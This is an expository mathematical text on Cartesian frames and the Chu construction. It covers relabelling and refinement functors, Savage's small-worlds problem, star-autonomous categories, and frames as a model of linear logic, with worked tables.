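So (g, h) is also a morphism from p°(C) to p°(D). Since p° preserves identities and composites, it is a functor from Chu(W) to Chu(V).

The functor also preserves biextensional equivalence. If C ≃ D, there are morphisms in both directions whose composites, in either order, send every option to itself or to a duplicate. Duplicate rows still agree in every cell after relabelling, so the same morphisms show that p°(C) ≃ p°(D).

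### Apples, oranges and chocolate

In an example from Garrabrant and colleagues, an agent chooses whether to ask for chocolate. The worlds are a, o and c, in which the agent gets an apple, an orange or chocolate. The environment determines which snacks are available.

| | Orange | Apple | Orange, chocolate | Apple, chocolate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | o | a | c | c |
| Don't ask | o | a | o | a |

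This frame has no duplicates. Now let V = {2, 3} be levels of enjoyment, with p(a) = p(o) = 2 and p(c) = 3. Relabelling gives the following frame.

| | Orange | Apple | Orange, chocolate | Apple, chocolate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Don't ask | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The first two columns are now identical, and so are the last two. Collapse removes one column from each pair.

| | Fruit | Fruit, chocolate |
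|---|---|---|
| Ask | 2 | 3 |
| Don't ask | 2 | 2 |

The coarse frame doesn't record which fruit the agent gets. If the agent had liked apples less and p had sent a to 1, all four columns would have remained.

The agent can ensure a set T of coarse worlds in p°(C) if and only if it can ensure in C the set of all worlds that p maps into T, since the same row ensures both. Here the agent can ensure {2} by not asking, just as it could ensure {a, o} before.

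### What appears only in the coarse frame

Relabelling can create morphisms. For example, the driver's deceptive interface existed only because her worlds were numbers. Abramsky (2009) shows in *Big Toy Models* that relabelling a Chu space never makes two different morphisms equal, and that it creates no new morphisms if p is injective.

Abramsky also gives a case in which a non-injective function does no harm. He represents a quantum system as a Chu space whose rows are states, whose columns are yes-or-no questions, and whose entries are the probabilities of "yes". Under a few technical conditions, the morphisms between such spaces correspond to the physical symmetries. Relabeling every probability above 0 as 1, or every probability below 1 as 0, adds morphisms that match no symmetry. But three labels are enough to avoid this, with 0 as "no", 1 as "yes" and everything in between as "maybe".

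An agent can also gain the ability to observe something. In *Functors and Coarse Worlds*, the fifth of his posts, Garrabrant describes an AI that must say whether a number is prime. Working out the answer makes the AI hot. It can also guess without thinking and stay cool, or waste energy and then guess. Each world specifies whether the number is prime, whether the answer was right, and the AI's temperature.

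| | Prime | Not prime |
|---|---|---|
| Compute, answer correctly | right, hot | right, hot |
| Compute, answer wrongly | wrong, hot | wrong, hot |
| Guess "prime" | right, cool | wrong, cool |
| Guess "not prime" | wrong, cool | right, cool |
| Waste energy, guess "prime" | right, hot | wrong, hot |
| Waste energy, guess "not prime" | wrong, hot | right, hot |

In this frame the AI can't observe whether the number is prime, because no row matches the cool guess "prime" when the number is prime and the cool guess "not prime" otherwise. Such a row would be right and cool in both columns. If the worlds leave out temperature, the first row matches the two guesses in this way, so the AI can observe whether the number is prime. Garrabrant concludes that what an agent can observe depends on the level of description as well as on the agent. Coarsening never removes an observation that the coarse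 worlds can still express, because a row that copies two others still copies them after relabelling.

### Payoffs as worlds

Applying a utility function u to every cell is also a relabelling, and it produces the payoff matrix u°(C). For a two-player game, the map sends each world to a pair of utilities. In the matching-pennies frame, let w₀ be a match, which the agent wins, and w₁ a mismatch, which the environment wins.

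| | e₀ | e₁ |
|---|---|---|
| a₀ | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) |
| a₁ | (−1, 1) | (1, −1) |

This is the normal form of the game. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* treats each pair of utilities as a coarse world, made up of all the worlds that give the two sides those utilities.

### Putting the detail back

Going from V to W is harder because p may have merged several worlds. In the snack example, a function from V to W that p undoes has to send 2 to either an apple or an orange. There are two such functions. Both send 3 to c, but qₒ sends 2 to o and qₐ sends 2 to a. Using only qₒ would mean assuming that the fruit is always an orange.

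Garrabrant and colleagues avoid this by letting the environment choose the function. They start with a frame over W whose agent options are the elements of V. In the snack example, R denotes this frame.

| R | qₒ | qₐ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | o | a |
| 3 | c | c |

In general, let R = (V, E, ·) be a frame over W. It defines a functor R° from Chu(V) to Chu(W), which sends a frame (B, F, ⋆) over V to the frame (B, F × E, ◇), where

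b ◇ (f, e) = (b ⋆ f) · e.

The options b and f first produce a coarse world b ⋆ f. This coarse world is one of R's agent options, so combining it with e gives a world in W. The functor sends a morphism (g, h) to (g, h′), where h′(f, e) = (h(f), e). If R has only one column, that column is a function from V to W, and R° uses it to relabel each world in V as a world in W.

Applying R° to the collapsed snack frame gives four columns.

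| | Fruit, qₒ | Fruit, qₐ | Fruit and chocolate, qₒ | Fruit and chocolate, qₐ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | o | a | c | c |
| Don't ask | o | a | o | a |

This is the original snack frame. Coarsening and then refining recovered it because the environment had picked the fruit. Suppose instead that the agent picks an apple or an orange from a bowl. Its frame has two rows and one column. Coarsening makes both entries 2, and collapse leaves a single cell. R° then turns that cell into one row with two columns, o and a, so the environment now picks the fruit.

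Garrabrant proves that the opposite round trip, refining a frame over V and then coarsening it, gives back an equivalent frame if R contains every function that p undoes. The only change is that each column appears once for every such function.

### Savage's small worlds

The problem of small worlds is whether the best act in a coarse frame such as p°(C) is also best in C. Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, imagines a person who makes one decision in a lifetime, by choosing a plan for every contingency. He calls this "utterly ridiculous" as a practical demand, since nobody could plan even a picnic that way. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, reads Savage as restricting his theory to small worlds, which leave out most of this detail, and complains that modern Bayesians apply it everywhere.

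In Savage's example, Jones is choosing between a sedan, a convertible and keeping his thousand dollars. How much he will enjoy the convertible depends on whether he gets a long holiday somewhere warm, so choosing it can lead to more than one outcome. Savage therefore defines a consequence in the small world as an act in the fully detailed "grand world". In the frame R, each coarse world is likewise a row whose result depends on the column.

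The coarse description can mislead, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a sunny summer and a rainy one are equally likely. A sedan is worth 12 to Jones in either, while a convertible is worth 30 in the sun and 10 in the rain. He can have a sedan for certain, or a ticket that wins a convertible if the summer is sunny and nothing if it is rainy.

| | Sunny | Rainy | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
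| Ticket, detailed worlds | 30 | 0 | 15 |
| Ticket, coarse worlds | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| Sedan, either description | 12 | 12 | 12 |

The coarse worlds leave out the weather, so a convertible gets its average value of 20, and the sedan looks better. The ticket is better in the detailed description because it delivers the convertible only when Jones would enjoy it most.

To avoid this error, Savage requires the average difference in value between any two consequences to be the same given any small-world event as it is overall. Here the convertible is worth 8 more than the sedan overall, but 18 more in the sun and 2 less in the rain. A draw of numbered tickets from a drum would normally meet the condition, since the numbers have no other bearing on Jones's life.

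A small world that fails the condition can still satisfy all of Savage's postulates of rational choice. Savage calls such a world a *pseudo-microcosm*. Its utilities are right, but its probabilities may be wrong. His example has infinitely many states, but Jones's two summers show the same effect. If the only prizes are a convertible and nothing, Jones values the ticket as highly as a 75% chance of a convertible from the drum. Someone who saw only these choices would infer that he gives sunshine a probability of 3/4, when he gives it 1/2. *A parsimonious theory of evidence-based choice* (2016) reports that Savage later linked his discussion of small worlds to this problem, in which the utility of a consequence may depend on the state of the world.

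Savage thought people were unlikely to mistake a pseudo-microcosm for a real microcosm, but he found no practical test to tell them apart. Checking his condition requires knowledge of the grand world, and small worlds are supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary.

The relabelling functor gives an exact answer when Jones's utility function u assigns the same number to any two worlds that p merges. In that case, u is p followed by some utility function v on V, so relabelling by p and then by v gives the same payoff matrix as relabelling by u. Any rule that chooses an act from the payoffs and the probabilities of the columns will therefore choose the same act in both descriptions. The condition on u is a version of Joyce's test for whether the description of an outcome is complete.

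When the test fails, as it does for the convertible, the functor doesn't determine which number to assign to the coarse world. Frames don't include probabilities, which we would need to calculate an average or check Savage's condition.

The functor R° doesn't repair this, because it combines every column of the coarse frame with every way of filling in the details. For Jones, the result includes a column in which the ticket wins because the summer is sunny and the convertible then arrives in the rain. A modeller would have to delete such columns by hand, using knowledge that neither the coarse frame nor R contains.

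More detail can also split the agent's own options. In *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, London and Mohseni (2025) describe an arborist and a baker who find a rare orange and must either divide it or fight over it. "Divide the orange" looks like a single act until they notice that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind. Suppose an act that seems to be worth 5 turns out to have two versions, worth 2 and 8. An agent who would have chosen a rival act worth 6 will now choose the better version instead. London and Mohseni prove that, under broad conditions, refining one's options and values before choosing has positive expected value. They assume that the agent doesn't expect refinement to raise or lower an act's value on average, but thinks the versions may differ in value. In a frame, collapse may have merged the two ways of dividing the orange into one row. R° would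 then let the environment determine who gets the seeds.

Loui, in *Defeasible Decisions* (2013), accepts that adding detail can change which act is best, and recommends enlarging small worlds as deliberation goes on. He says Savage thought such a change impossible, which is hard to reconcile with Savage's worry about pseudo-microcosms. Shafer, in *Savage Revisited* (1986), also does without a general guarantee. He regards small worlds as frameworks that people construct, and an expected-utility analysis as an argument that compares a decision to a gambler's choice in a game of chance, which is a good comparison for some decisions and a poor one for others. Savage could give no criteria for selecting a small world and thought it might always take judgment and experience, and the same is true of choosing V and p.

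## The Chu construction and star-autonomous categories

Frames, their morphisms and their duals are one case of the Chu construction, which also gives two ways of combining a pair of frames into a new one. The category theorist Michael Barr came across the construction while looking for self-dual categories. His short history of it, *The Chu Construction*, begins with a sabbatical in Zürich in 1975. He wanted a self-dual category in which the arrows from one object to another form an object of the category, and the dual of any object consists of the arrows from it to one fixed object, the *dualizing object*.

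Few known categories had both objects of arrows and a dualizing object. Finite abelian groups have objects of arrows but no dualizing object. Locally compact abelian groups have a dualizing object, the circle, but Barr knew of no systematic way to turn the arrows between any two of them into another such group. By the end of the year he had found a few more categories with both features, most of them through a lot of ad hoc work.

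The general method came from textbooks on topological vector spaces, which often discussed *pairs*. A pair consists of two vector spaces and a rule that assigns a number to each choice of one vector from each space. George Mackey introduced pairs in his 1942 doctoral thesis. Barr wrote down the obvious arrows between pairs and asked whether they formed a pair too. They did, and nothing in the argument depended on vector spaces. Barr writes that the number of known examples of ∗-autonomous categories grew "from six to infinity". He left the details to his student Po-Hsiang Chu, who needed a topic for a master's thesis. Chu finished the thesis in 1978, and it appeared the next year as an appendix to Barr's monograph *∗-Autonomous Categories*.

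Barr and everyone else then more or less forgot the construction until 1987, when Barr learned of Jean-Yves Girard's linear logic, which star-autonomous categories model. The computer scientists Vaughan Pratt and Vineet Gupta later arrived at Chu's category by a different route. Barr concludes in his 1996 paper *The Chu Construction* that the idea had "a number of midwives, but no real discoverer".

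Several of Chu's proofs relied on a forthcoming theorem by M. E. Szabo, which never appeared and whose claims others later questioned. Barr's *∗-Autonomous categories and linear logic* (1999) describes two ways around this gap. The simpler one works whenever arrows out of the unit object can distinguish any two arrows. In Set the unit is a one-element set, and two functions that agree on every element are equal, so the gap doesn't affect frames.

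### Closed categories and dualizing objects

A category is **monoidal** if it has a tensor product ⊗, which combines any two objects into a third, and a unit object I. The objects X ⊗ I and I ⊗ X must be isomorphic to X, and (X ⊗ Y) ⊗ Z must be isomorphic to X ⊗ (Y ⊗ Z). The category is **symmetric** if X ⊗ Y is also isomorphic to Y ⊗ X. These isomorphisms must be consistent with one another. Set is an example, with X × Y as the tensor product and a one-element set as the unit.

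A symmetric monoidal category is **closed** if it has an **internal hom**, an object X ⊸ Z that represents the arrows from X to Z. Arrows from X ⊗ Y to Z must correspond one to one, in a natural way, with arrows from Y to X ⊸ Z. In Set, X ⊸ Z is the set of functions from X to Z, and the correspondence turns a function of two arguments x and y into a function that takes y and returns a function of x. For example, if X has two elements, Y three and Z four, there are 4⁶ = 4,096 functions from X × Y to Z. There are 4² = 16 functions from X to Z, so there are also 16³ = 4,096 functions from Y to X ⊸ Z.

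For a fixed object d, every object X has an arrow to its double dual, (X ⊸ d) ⊸ d. In Set, this arrow sends an element x to the function "evaluate at x". If the arrow is an isomorphism for every X, then d is a **dualizing object**. A closed symmetric monoidal category with a dualizing object is **star-autonomous**. X* is short for X ⊸ d.

Barr's standard example of a star-autonomous category is the category of finite-dimensional vector spaces over a field, where the field itself is the dualizing object. The dual of a space consists of its linear functionals, which are the linear maps from the space to the field. Taking the dual twice gives back the original space, but this fails in infinite dimensions. Another example is the category of sets and relations, in which every set is its own dual.

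Set is not star-autonomous, because no choice of d makes every set X isomorphic to its double dual. If d has at most one element, then so does every double dual. If d has two or more elements, X ⊸ d is larger than X, and the double dual is larger still. For example, if X and d each have two elements, the double dual has 16.

### Chu's recipe

The Chu construction builds a star-autonomous category Chu(M, d) from a closed symmetric monoidal category M with *pullbacks* and any object d of M. In Set, the pullback of p: X → Z and q: Y → Z is the set of pairs (x, y) with p(x) = q(y). In other categories, pullbacks are defined by a universal property, as products are.

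An object of Chu(M, d) is a triple (X, X′, r), where r is an arrow from X ⊗ X′ to d. A morphism from (X, X′, r) to (Y, Y′, s) consists of an arrow f: X → Y and an arrow f′: Y′ → X′. Applying f and then s must give the same arrow from X ⊗ Y′ to d as applying f′ and then r. The dual of (X, X′, r) is (X′, X, r†), where r† swaps its two inputs and then applies r. When M is Set and d is W, these are the definitions of a frame, a morphism and a transpose.

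The internal hom and the tensor take more thought. Barr found them by writing down what he could guess and solving for the rest. The first component of the hom from (X, X′) to (Y, Y′) ought to be the object of morphisms between them, and the first component of their tensor product ought to be X ⊗ Y. That left the second component of each unknown. But in any star-autonomous category,

P ⊗ Q ≅ (P ⊸ Q*)*.

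Taking a dual swaps the two components, so the missing component of the tensor has to be the object of morphisms from (X, X′) to (Y′, Y), the dual of (Y, Y′). The same reasoning gives X ⊗ Y′ as the missing component of the hom. Barr points out that this argument proves nothing, but adds that "amazingly, it all works".

Pullbacks make the morphisms into an object of M. An arrow from X to Y, together with s, gives an arrow from X ⊗ Y′ to d, and an arrow from Y′ to X′, together with r, gives another. So X ⊸ Y and Y′ ⊸ X′ both map to (X ⊗ Y′) ⊸ d. The pullback of these two maps contains exactly the pairs that give the same arrow, which are the morphisms.

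### The internal hom of two frames

Let C = (A, E, ·) and D = (B, F, ⋆) be frames over W, and write hom(C, D) for the set of morphisms from C to D. The recipe gives

C ⊸ D = (hom(C, D), A × F, •), where (g, h) • (a, f) = g(a) ⋆ f = a · h(f).

Each row of this frame is the matrix of a morphism, written out on a single line. In the example of the driver who discovered a countryside road, there are exactly two morphisms from her old frame to her new one: the obvious one and the deceptive one that always sends her down the highway. The old frame has two roads and the new one has three kinds of weather, so the internal hom has six columns.

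| | Seaside, rain | Seaside, cloud | Seaside, sun | Highway, rain | Highway, cloud | Highway, sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 1 | 5 | 7 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Deceptive | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The agent of this frame chooses the interface, and the environment chooses the weather and the road the driver asks for. Four of the columns are identical, and after collapse the frame happens to be the driver's old one. Collapsing an internal hom merges homotopic morphisms because their rows are identical.

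### The tensor of two matching-pennies frames

The tensor is the dual of the hom from C to D*:

C ⊗ D = (A × B, hom(C, D*), •), where (a, b) • (g, h) = b ⋆ g(a) = a · h(b).

In Garrabrant's theory, the tensor of C and D describes two agents acting as a team. Each of its agent options is a pair, with one option from each frame. Each of its environment options is a morphism (g, h) from C to D*, where g maps A to F and h maps B to E. The map g turns an option of C's agent into an environment for D's agent, and h turns an option of D's agent into an environment for C's agent. For every pair of options, the two resulting combinations of option and environment must give the same world.

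Let C and D both be the matching-pennies frame, with agent options a₀ and a₁ in C, and b₀ and b₁ in D. A morphism from C to D* gives a grid of worlds with a row for each a and a column for each b. Every row of the grid must be a column of D, and every column of the grid must be a column of C, so each must be (w₀, w₁) or (w₁, w₀). The top left cell therefore determines the rest, which leaves two possible grids, φ₀ with w₀ in that cell and φ₁ with w₁. Each grid comes from exactly one morphism because neither frame has duplicate columns. The tensor C ⊗ D therefore has four rows, one for each pair of agent options, and two columns, one for each morphism.

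| | φ₀ | φ₁ |
|---|---|---|
| (a₀, b₀) | w₀ | w₁ |
| (a₀, b₁) | w₁ | w₀ |
| (a₁, b₀) | w₁ | w₀ |
| (a₁, b₁) | w₀ | w₁ |

The top and bottom rows are identical, and so are the middle two. Collapse leaves the rows (w₀, w₁) and (w₁, w₀), which is matching pennies again. A lamp with three switches behaves this way if flipping any switch always changes whether the lamp is lit. Someone who controls one switch has a matching-pennies frame, and so does someone who controls two, because the second switch adds nothing to what they can do with the first.

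Neither original frame had duplicates, but their tensor does. Someone who wanted to work only with biextensional frames would have to merge identical rows after every tensor and identical columns after every internal hom. *Topological ∗-autonomous categories, revisited* (2016) reports that with corrections of this kind the biextensional objects form a star-autonomous category of their own. (The paper assigns the two corrections the other way round, but here the repeats in the tensor are in the rows.)

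### When the tensor has no columns

Let C and D be the two-row umbrella frame. Every row and column of the crossword must be (ur, nr) or (us, ns), the frame's two columns. Both end with a world in which the agent has no umbrella, so the top row must end with nr or ns. But the right-hand column must start with ur or us, and the two share the top right cell. The crossword therefore has no solution, so the tensor has four rows and no columns, and it collapses to ⊤.

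The failure comes from the option (u, n), which pairs an umbrella in one frame with no umbrella in the other, even though both frames must lead to the same world. The same conflict arises whenever one agent can ensure a set S and the other can ensure its complement, since b ⋆ g(a) = a · h(b) would then be both inside S and outside it. So the tensor of a frame with itself has no columns if its agent can control at least one set. The matching-pennies frame avoids this because its agent can ensure only sets that contain both w₀ and w₁.

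A tensor can be empty without any such clash. Let C be matching pennies and D the frame with a single cell, w₀. C's agent can't rule out w₀, and D's agent can't rule out anything that C's agent can ensure. But the crossword would have two rows and one column, filled entirely with w₀, and no column of matching pennies has w₀ in both cells. The environments are incompatible because D's environment always gives w₀, while in C the agent's choice always changes the outcome.

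The rows of a tensor C ⊗ D are easy to write down, but finding its columns means finding morphisms from C to D*, and deciding whether any such morphism exists is NP-complete.

Empty tensors also show how frames differ from finite-dimensional vector spaces, where the dual of a tensor product is the tensor product of the duals. The agent of ⊥ can choose any world. If W has two or more worlds, two such agents can choose different worlds, so ⊥ ⊗ ⊥ has no columns and its dual has no rows. But the dual of ⊥ is 1, so the tensor product of the duals is 1 ⊗ 1 = 1, which has one row.

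### Checking that the category is star-autonomous

In Chu(Set, W), the unit of the tensor is 1 and the dualizing object is ⊥. A morphism from 1 to a frame picks out one of that frame's agent options. The columns of 1 ⊗ C are the morphisms from 1 to C*, so there is one for each column of C. The worlds also match, so 1 ⊗ C ≅ C.

The dual should be the internal hom into the dualizing object, C* ≅ C ⊸ ⊥. The agent options of C ⊸ ⊥ are the morphisms from C to ⊥. As before, there is one for each environment option e of C, and its forward function g is the column of e. The environment options of C ⊸ ⊥ are the pairs (a, j), where j is the single environment option of ⊥. In the row for e and the column for (a, j), the world is

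g(a) ⋆ j = (a · e) ⋆ j = a · e.

So C ⊸ ⊥ is C with its rows and columns swapped. Since C** = C, it follows that (C ⊸ ⊥) ⊸ ⊥ ≅ C, as the definition of a dualizing object requires.

The remaining condition is the correspondence between tensor and hom, which nLab leaves as an exercise. For a third frame K = (P, Q, ⋄), morphisms from C ⊗ D to K should correspond to morphisms from C to D ⊸ K.

A morphism from C ⊗ D to K has a forward function k: A × B → P. Its backward function sends each q in Q to a morphism from C to D*, which consists of a function from A to F and a function from B to E. Letting q vary turns these into functions l: A × Q → F and m: B × Q → E. The conditions on the morphisms amount to

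k(a, b) ⋄ q = b ⋆ l(a, q) = a · m(b, q) for all a, b and q.

A morphism from C to D ⊸ K has a forward function that sends each a to a morphism from D to K, which consists of a function from B to P and a function from Q to F. As a varies, these two functions give k and l. The backward function, from B × Q to E, is m. The conditions are the same two equations, so both kinds of morphism consist of the same three functions.

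*The 2-Chu-Dialectica construction and the polycategory of multivariable adjunctions* (2018) builds on this symmetry. A *polycategory* allows arrows with several sources and several targets, and here an arrow from C and D to K is a triple (k, l, m) of this kind. These triples are defined even when M lacks pullbacks. If M is closed and has pullbacks, a single object, the tensor of C and D, can replace the two as the source.

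### Sets as frames

Any set X gives a frame (X, W^X, eval), where W^X is the set of all functions from X to W and eval(x, f) = f(x). Every possible column appears in this frame. If X and W both have two elements, the frame is as follows.

| | f₀ | f₁ | f₂ | f₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₀ | w₀ | w₀ | w₁ | w₁ |
| x₁ | w₀ | w₁ | w₀ | w₁ |

Each row contains every world, so the agent has a choice but can't ensure anything except W.

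A morphism from the frame for X to the frame for Y amounts to a function g: X → Y. The adjointness condition requires the map h on columns to satisfy h(f)(x) = f(g(x)), so h sends each f to f ∘ g. This composite is always a column of the frame for X, so each g gives exactly one morphism. Set therefore *embeds* in Chu(Set, W), and the embedding turns products of sets into tensors of frames.

More generally, morphisms from the frame for X to any frame C = (A, E, ·) correspond to functions from X to A. The environment does not restrict these functions, because the frame for X always contains the column required for h. When X has one element, its frame is 1, which gives the earlier result that morphisms from 1 pick out agent options. The functor that sends each frame to its set of agent options is thus right adjoint to the embedding, so Set is a coreflective subcategory. By duality, the opposite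 of Set embeds as a reflective subcategory, with X as the set of columns. Manzouri also shows this for the general construction.

The embedding does not send the set W to the dualizing object ⊥. For the four umbrella worlds, the frame for W has 4⁴ = 256 columns, one for each function from W to itself, while ⊥ has a single column, which lists each world once. So the embedding preserves the tensor of Set, but the Chu construction adds a new kind of dual.

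### The universal property

The formulas in Chu's construction came from a lucky guess, and for years no one had described the resulting category as the largest or smallest with some property. Pavlović (1993) gives such a description in *Chu I*, proving that the Chu construction is right adjoint to the functor that keeps only the closed structure and dualizing object of a star-autonomous category. Chu(M, d) is therefore the *cofree* star-autonomous category on M and d. The proof assumes that the categories have pullbacks and *pushouts*, which are pullbacks with the arrows reversed. Set has both.

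For frames, the theorem works as follows. Let S be a star-autonomous category with dualizing object ⊥. Let F be a functor from S to Set that comes with a function from F(X) × F(Y) to F(X ⊗ Y) for each X and Y, and with a function from F(⊥) to W. These functions must be compatible with the rest of the structure. Then there is essentially one way to lift F to a functor from S to Chu(Set, W) that preserves duals and gives back F when one forgets the environments. It sends X to the frame with agent options F(X) and environment options F(X*), whose evaluation map is the composite

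F(X) × F(X*) → F(X ⊗ X*) → F(⊥) → W.

Finite-dimensional vector spaces over the two-element field, where the only numbers are 0 and 1 and 1 + 1 = 0, give an example. Let F send each space to its set of vectors, and let W be {0, 1}. Each space becomes a frame with vectors as rows and linear functionals as columns, and each cell holds the functional's value at the vector. The one-dimensional space has two vectors, 0 and 1, and two functionals, which multiply by 0 and by 1. Only the cell for 1 × 1 contains a 1, so this is the handshake frame, with 1 for a handshake and 0 for none.

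The universal property also explains why a frame has three parts. nLab considers the simplest structure with duals that contains a given object x. This structure must also contain x* and a pairing of x with x*. Mapping it into Set, with W as the target for pairings, means choosing a set A for x, a set E for x* and an evaluation map from A × E to W.

Pavlović reports a complaint about an earlier version of his theorem, that the setting in which the construction was universal was ad hoc even if the construction itself wasn't. He responded by deriving it from a more general construction, which turns any functor into an equivalence of categories. He also proves that a closed category with a chosen object can be a coalgebra for the Chu construction in essentially one way, and only if the chosen object is dualizing. Being star-autonomous is therefore a property of such a category and requires no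 further choices. But the theorem gives little reason to prefer Chu(Set, W) to some other category of tables if a modeller has no use for the dual.

The Chu construction also acts on functors. Applying it to the identity functor on Set together with a function p: W → V gives the relabelling functor p°. This functor respects the tensor in one direction only. Every column of C ⊗ D is also a column of p°(C) ⊗ p°(D), but relabelling can create morphisms, and therefore more columns. For example, the tensor of two umbrella frames has no columns. If p merges all four worlds into one, every pair of functions becomes a morphism, and the tensor of the relabelled frames has 4 × 4 = 16 columns. Combining agents and then dropping detail can therefore give a different frame from dropping detail first.

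### Why the worlds need no structure

Garrabrant and colleagues require only that W be a set. Its elements need no order, distance or probability, because the Chu construction allows d to be any object of M. Pavlović remarks that the closed structure of M "does not restrict the choice of ⊥ in any way". The construction makes d dualizing by adding a second component to every object, so d doesn't need to be dualizing, or have any other special property, beforehand.

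Barr's 1996 paper gives a more detailed reason. If W has only one world, every cell of every matrix is the same, so a frame is just a pair of sets (A, E), and a morphism from (A, E) to (B, F) is any pair of functions A → B and F → E. Barr recovers all the other Chu categories from this trivial one.

For any set W, consider the pair (1, W), where 1 is now a one-element set. It has a multiplication, a morphism from (1, W) ⊗ (1, W) to (1, W). The tensor product is (1, W × W), and since morphisms run backward on the second component, the multiplication needs a function from W to W × W. We can use the copying function, which sends w to (w, w). This function exists for every set, so W itself doesn't need a multiplication.

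(1, W) can act on other pairs, as a ring of numbers acts on vectors. An action on (A, E) is a morphism from (1, W) ⊗ (A, E) to (A, E). The tensor is (A, E × W^A), so the backward function goes from E to E × W^A. By the laws for an action, this function sends e to e itself together with a function from A to W, which is a column. An action of (1, W) on (A, E) is therefore an evaluation map, and a frame over W is exactly a pair of sets with an action of (1, W).

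Chu(Set, W) depends only on how many worlds there are, because any one-to-one correspondence between two sets of worlds translates every frame, morphism and tensor from one category to the other. A modeller can use an order on W to interpret the frames, but the order doesn't change the category. Replacing Set with the category of ordered sets could make the order matter. The agent's options and the environment's options would then need orders too, and the evaluation map would have to preserve order.

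### Interventions and contexts in quantum physics

Physicists who study causality in quantum theory often describe an event by what an agent in a laboratory can do there, such as choosing a device's settings and reading its outcomes. They treat the rest of spacetime as a context, a process with a hole into which the agent's intervention fits. *A BV-Category of Spacetime Interventions* (Hefford and Wilson, 2025) uses the Chu construction to combine the two. Each object consists of a space of interventions, a space of contexts, and a rule for evaluating a context on an intervention. The base category consists of families of sets indexed by the inputs and outputs of physical processes, rather than the plain sets used for Cartesian frames. The chosen object d is the family of the processes themselves, so evaluating a context on an intervention gives a process, much as a row and a column of a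 Cartesian frame give a world.

The Chu construction is needed here because the base category has only a weak dual. Even for the simplest interventions, taking the dual twice need not give back the original. The construction makes contexts a separate component, so the dual swaps the two components, and swapping twice always gives back the original.

The same interventions can also be paired with different contexts. We could allow every context that is mathematically possible, but for finite-dimensional reversible quantum processes this includes some pathological contexts that can't act consistently on two halves of a joint process. Hefford and Wilson instead allow only *combs*, which act before and after the intervention, possibly with a memory connecting the two steps. This restores consistency but makes the notion of context less abstract. A modeller makes the same kind of choice when deciding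 which columns to include in a Cartesian frame.

Their main theorem shows that if the base category has a second tensor, for doing one thing after another, and d has a multiplication, then the Chu category inherits this tensor. The dual of a sequence is then the sequence of the duals in the same order. In Set, with × as both tensors, W would need an associative multiplication with a unit, and two frames would combine into one with agent options A × B, environment options E × F and the world (a · e)(b ⋆ f). If the worlds are numbers and the multiplication is addition, the combined frame describes two separate decisions whose payoffs are added. For the driver with two roads and three kinds of weather, combining two days gives a frame with four rows and nine columns.

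## Chu spaces as a model of linear logic

The star-autonomous structure of Chu(W) makes frames a model of most of linear logic. In ordinary logic, a proof can use a premise several times (by the rule of *contraction*) or not at all (by the rule of *weakening*). *Linear Logic* (Girard, 1987) drops both rules, so a proof must use each premise exactly once.

Linear logic has two forms of "and". To prove "A and B", one needs a proof of A and a proof of B, and the rule for combining them has two versions. The first lists the premises of both proofs side by side. The second requires both proofs to have the same premises and lists them only once. The two versions are equivalent in ordinary logic, where one can always copy a premise or add an unneeded one. In linear logic, they define different connectives, with the first giving A ⊗ B and the second A & B. Girard notes that A implies A & A but not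 A ⊗ A.

For example, a vending machine that supplies tea ⊗ coffee gives the customer both drinks. One that supplies tea & coffee gives whichever drink the customer chooses. One that supplies tea ⊕ coffee gives one of the two, but the machine determines which.

Linear logic has two versions of "or", ⊕ and ⅋ (pronounced "par"). Unlike ⊕, ⅋ has no everyday reading. Girard found A ⅋ B by De Morgan's rule, negating A and B, joining the negations with ⊗, and negating the result. The same steps with & in place of ⊗ give A ⊕ B. Negating a formula twice gives back the original, just as transposing a frame twice does. The implication A ⊸ B is (not A) ⅋ B.

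### The connectives as operations on frames

Let C = (A, E, ·) and D = (B, F, ⋆) be frames over W. Each connective of linear logic corresponds to an operation on frames, and each constant corresponds to a frame.

| Symbol | Role in the logic | Agent options | Environment options | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C* | "not" | E | A | The agent and the environment trade places. |
| C ⊗ D | "and" (multiplicative) | A × B | hom(C, D*) | The two agents act as a team. |
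| C ⅋ D | "or" (multiplicative) | hom(C*, D) | E × F | The two environments act as a team, and the agent is whatever is left over. |
| C ⊸ D | "implies" | hom(C, D) | A × F | The agent picks an interface that lets C's agent play D. |
| C & D | "and" (additive) | A × B | E ⊔ F | The environment picks which frame to play, and the agent can see which. |
| C ⊕ D | "or" (additive) | A ⊔ B | E × F | The agent picks which frame to play. |
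| 1 | unit of ⊗ | one | W | The environment picks the world. |
| ⊥ | unit of ⅋ | W | one | The agent picks the world. |
| ⊤ | unit of & | one | none | The agent faces no environment. |
| 0 | unit of ⊕ | none | one | The agent has no options. |

In one of Garrabrant's examples, Jack, Kate and Luke vote on whether to have a party, and each world specifies who votes for it. Each voter's frame has two rows for the voter's own choice and four columns for the other two votes. In the tensor of Jack's and Kate's frames, the agent casts both their votes and the environment casts Luke's. This tensor is the dual of Luke's frame, up to the names of the options.

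The same vote illustrates ⅋. Suppose one agent is Kate and Luke, and another is Jack and Luke. Together, the two pairs control all three votes. The ⅋ of their frames is Luke's frame, so its agent is the member the two pairs share. If the worlds also included the weather, which neither pair controls, the ⅋ would have no rows. Garrabrant expects to use ⅋ rarely, because it is hard to think of simple examples in which two agents control everything.

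### Sum and product

The evaluation map of the sum C ⊕ D looks up the frame that the agent chose. For x in A ⊔ B and (e, f) in E × F,

x ◇ (e, f) = x · e if x is in A, and x ⋆ f if x is in B.

In the product C & D, the environment's option determines which frame to look up. For (a, b) in A × B and z in E ⊔ F,

(a, b) ◇ z = a · z if z is in E, and b ⋆ z if z is in F.

Transposing the matrix of a sum gives the matrix of a product, and vice versa, so (C ⊕ D)* = C* & D*. Neither definition requires comparing a world in C with a world in D, so relabelling the worlds preserves sums and products exactly, but not tensors.

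A rain frame has rows ur and nr and the single column r, and a sun frame has rows us and ns and the single column s. In each, the agent only decides whether to carry an umbrella. The product of the two frames has a row for each pair of decisions, one for rain and one for sun.

| | r | s |
|---|---|---|
| (u, u) | ur | us |
| (u, n) | ur | ns |
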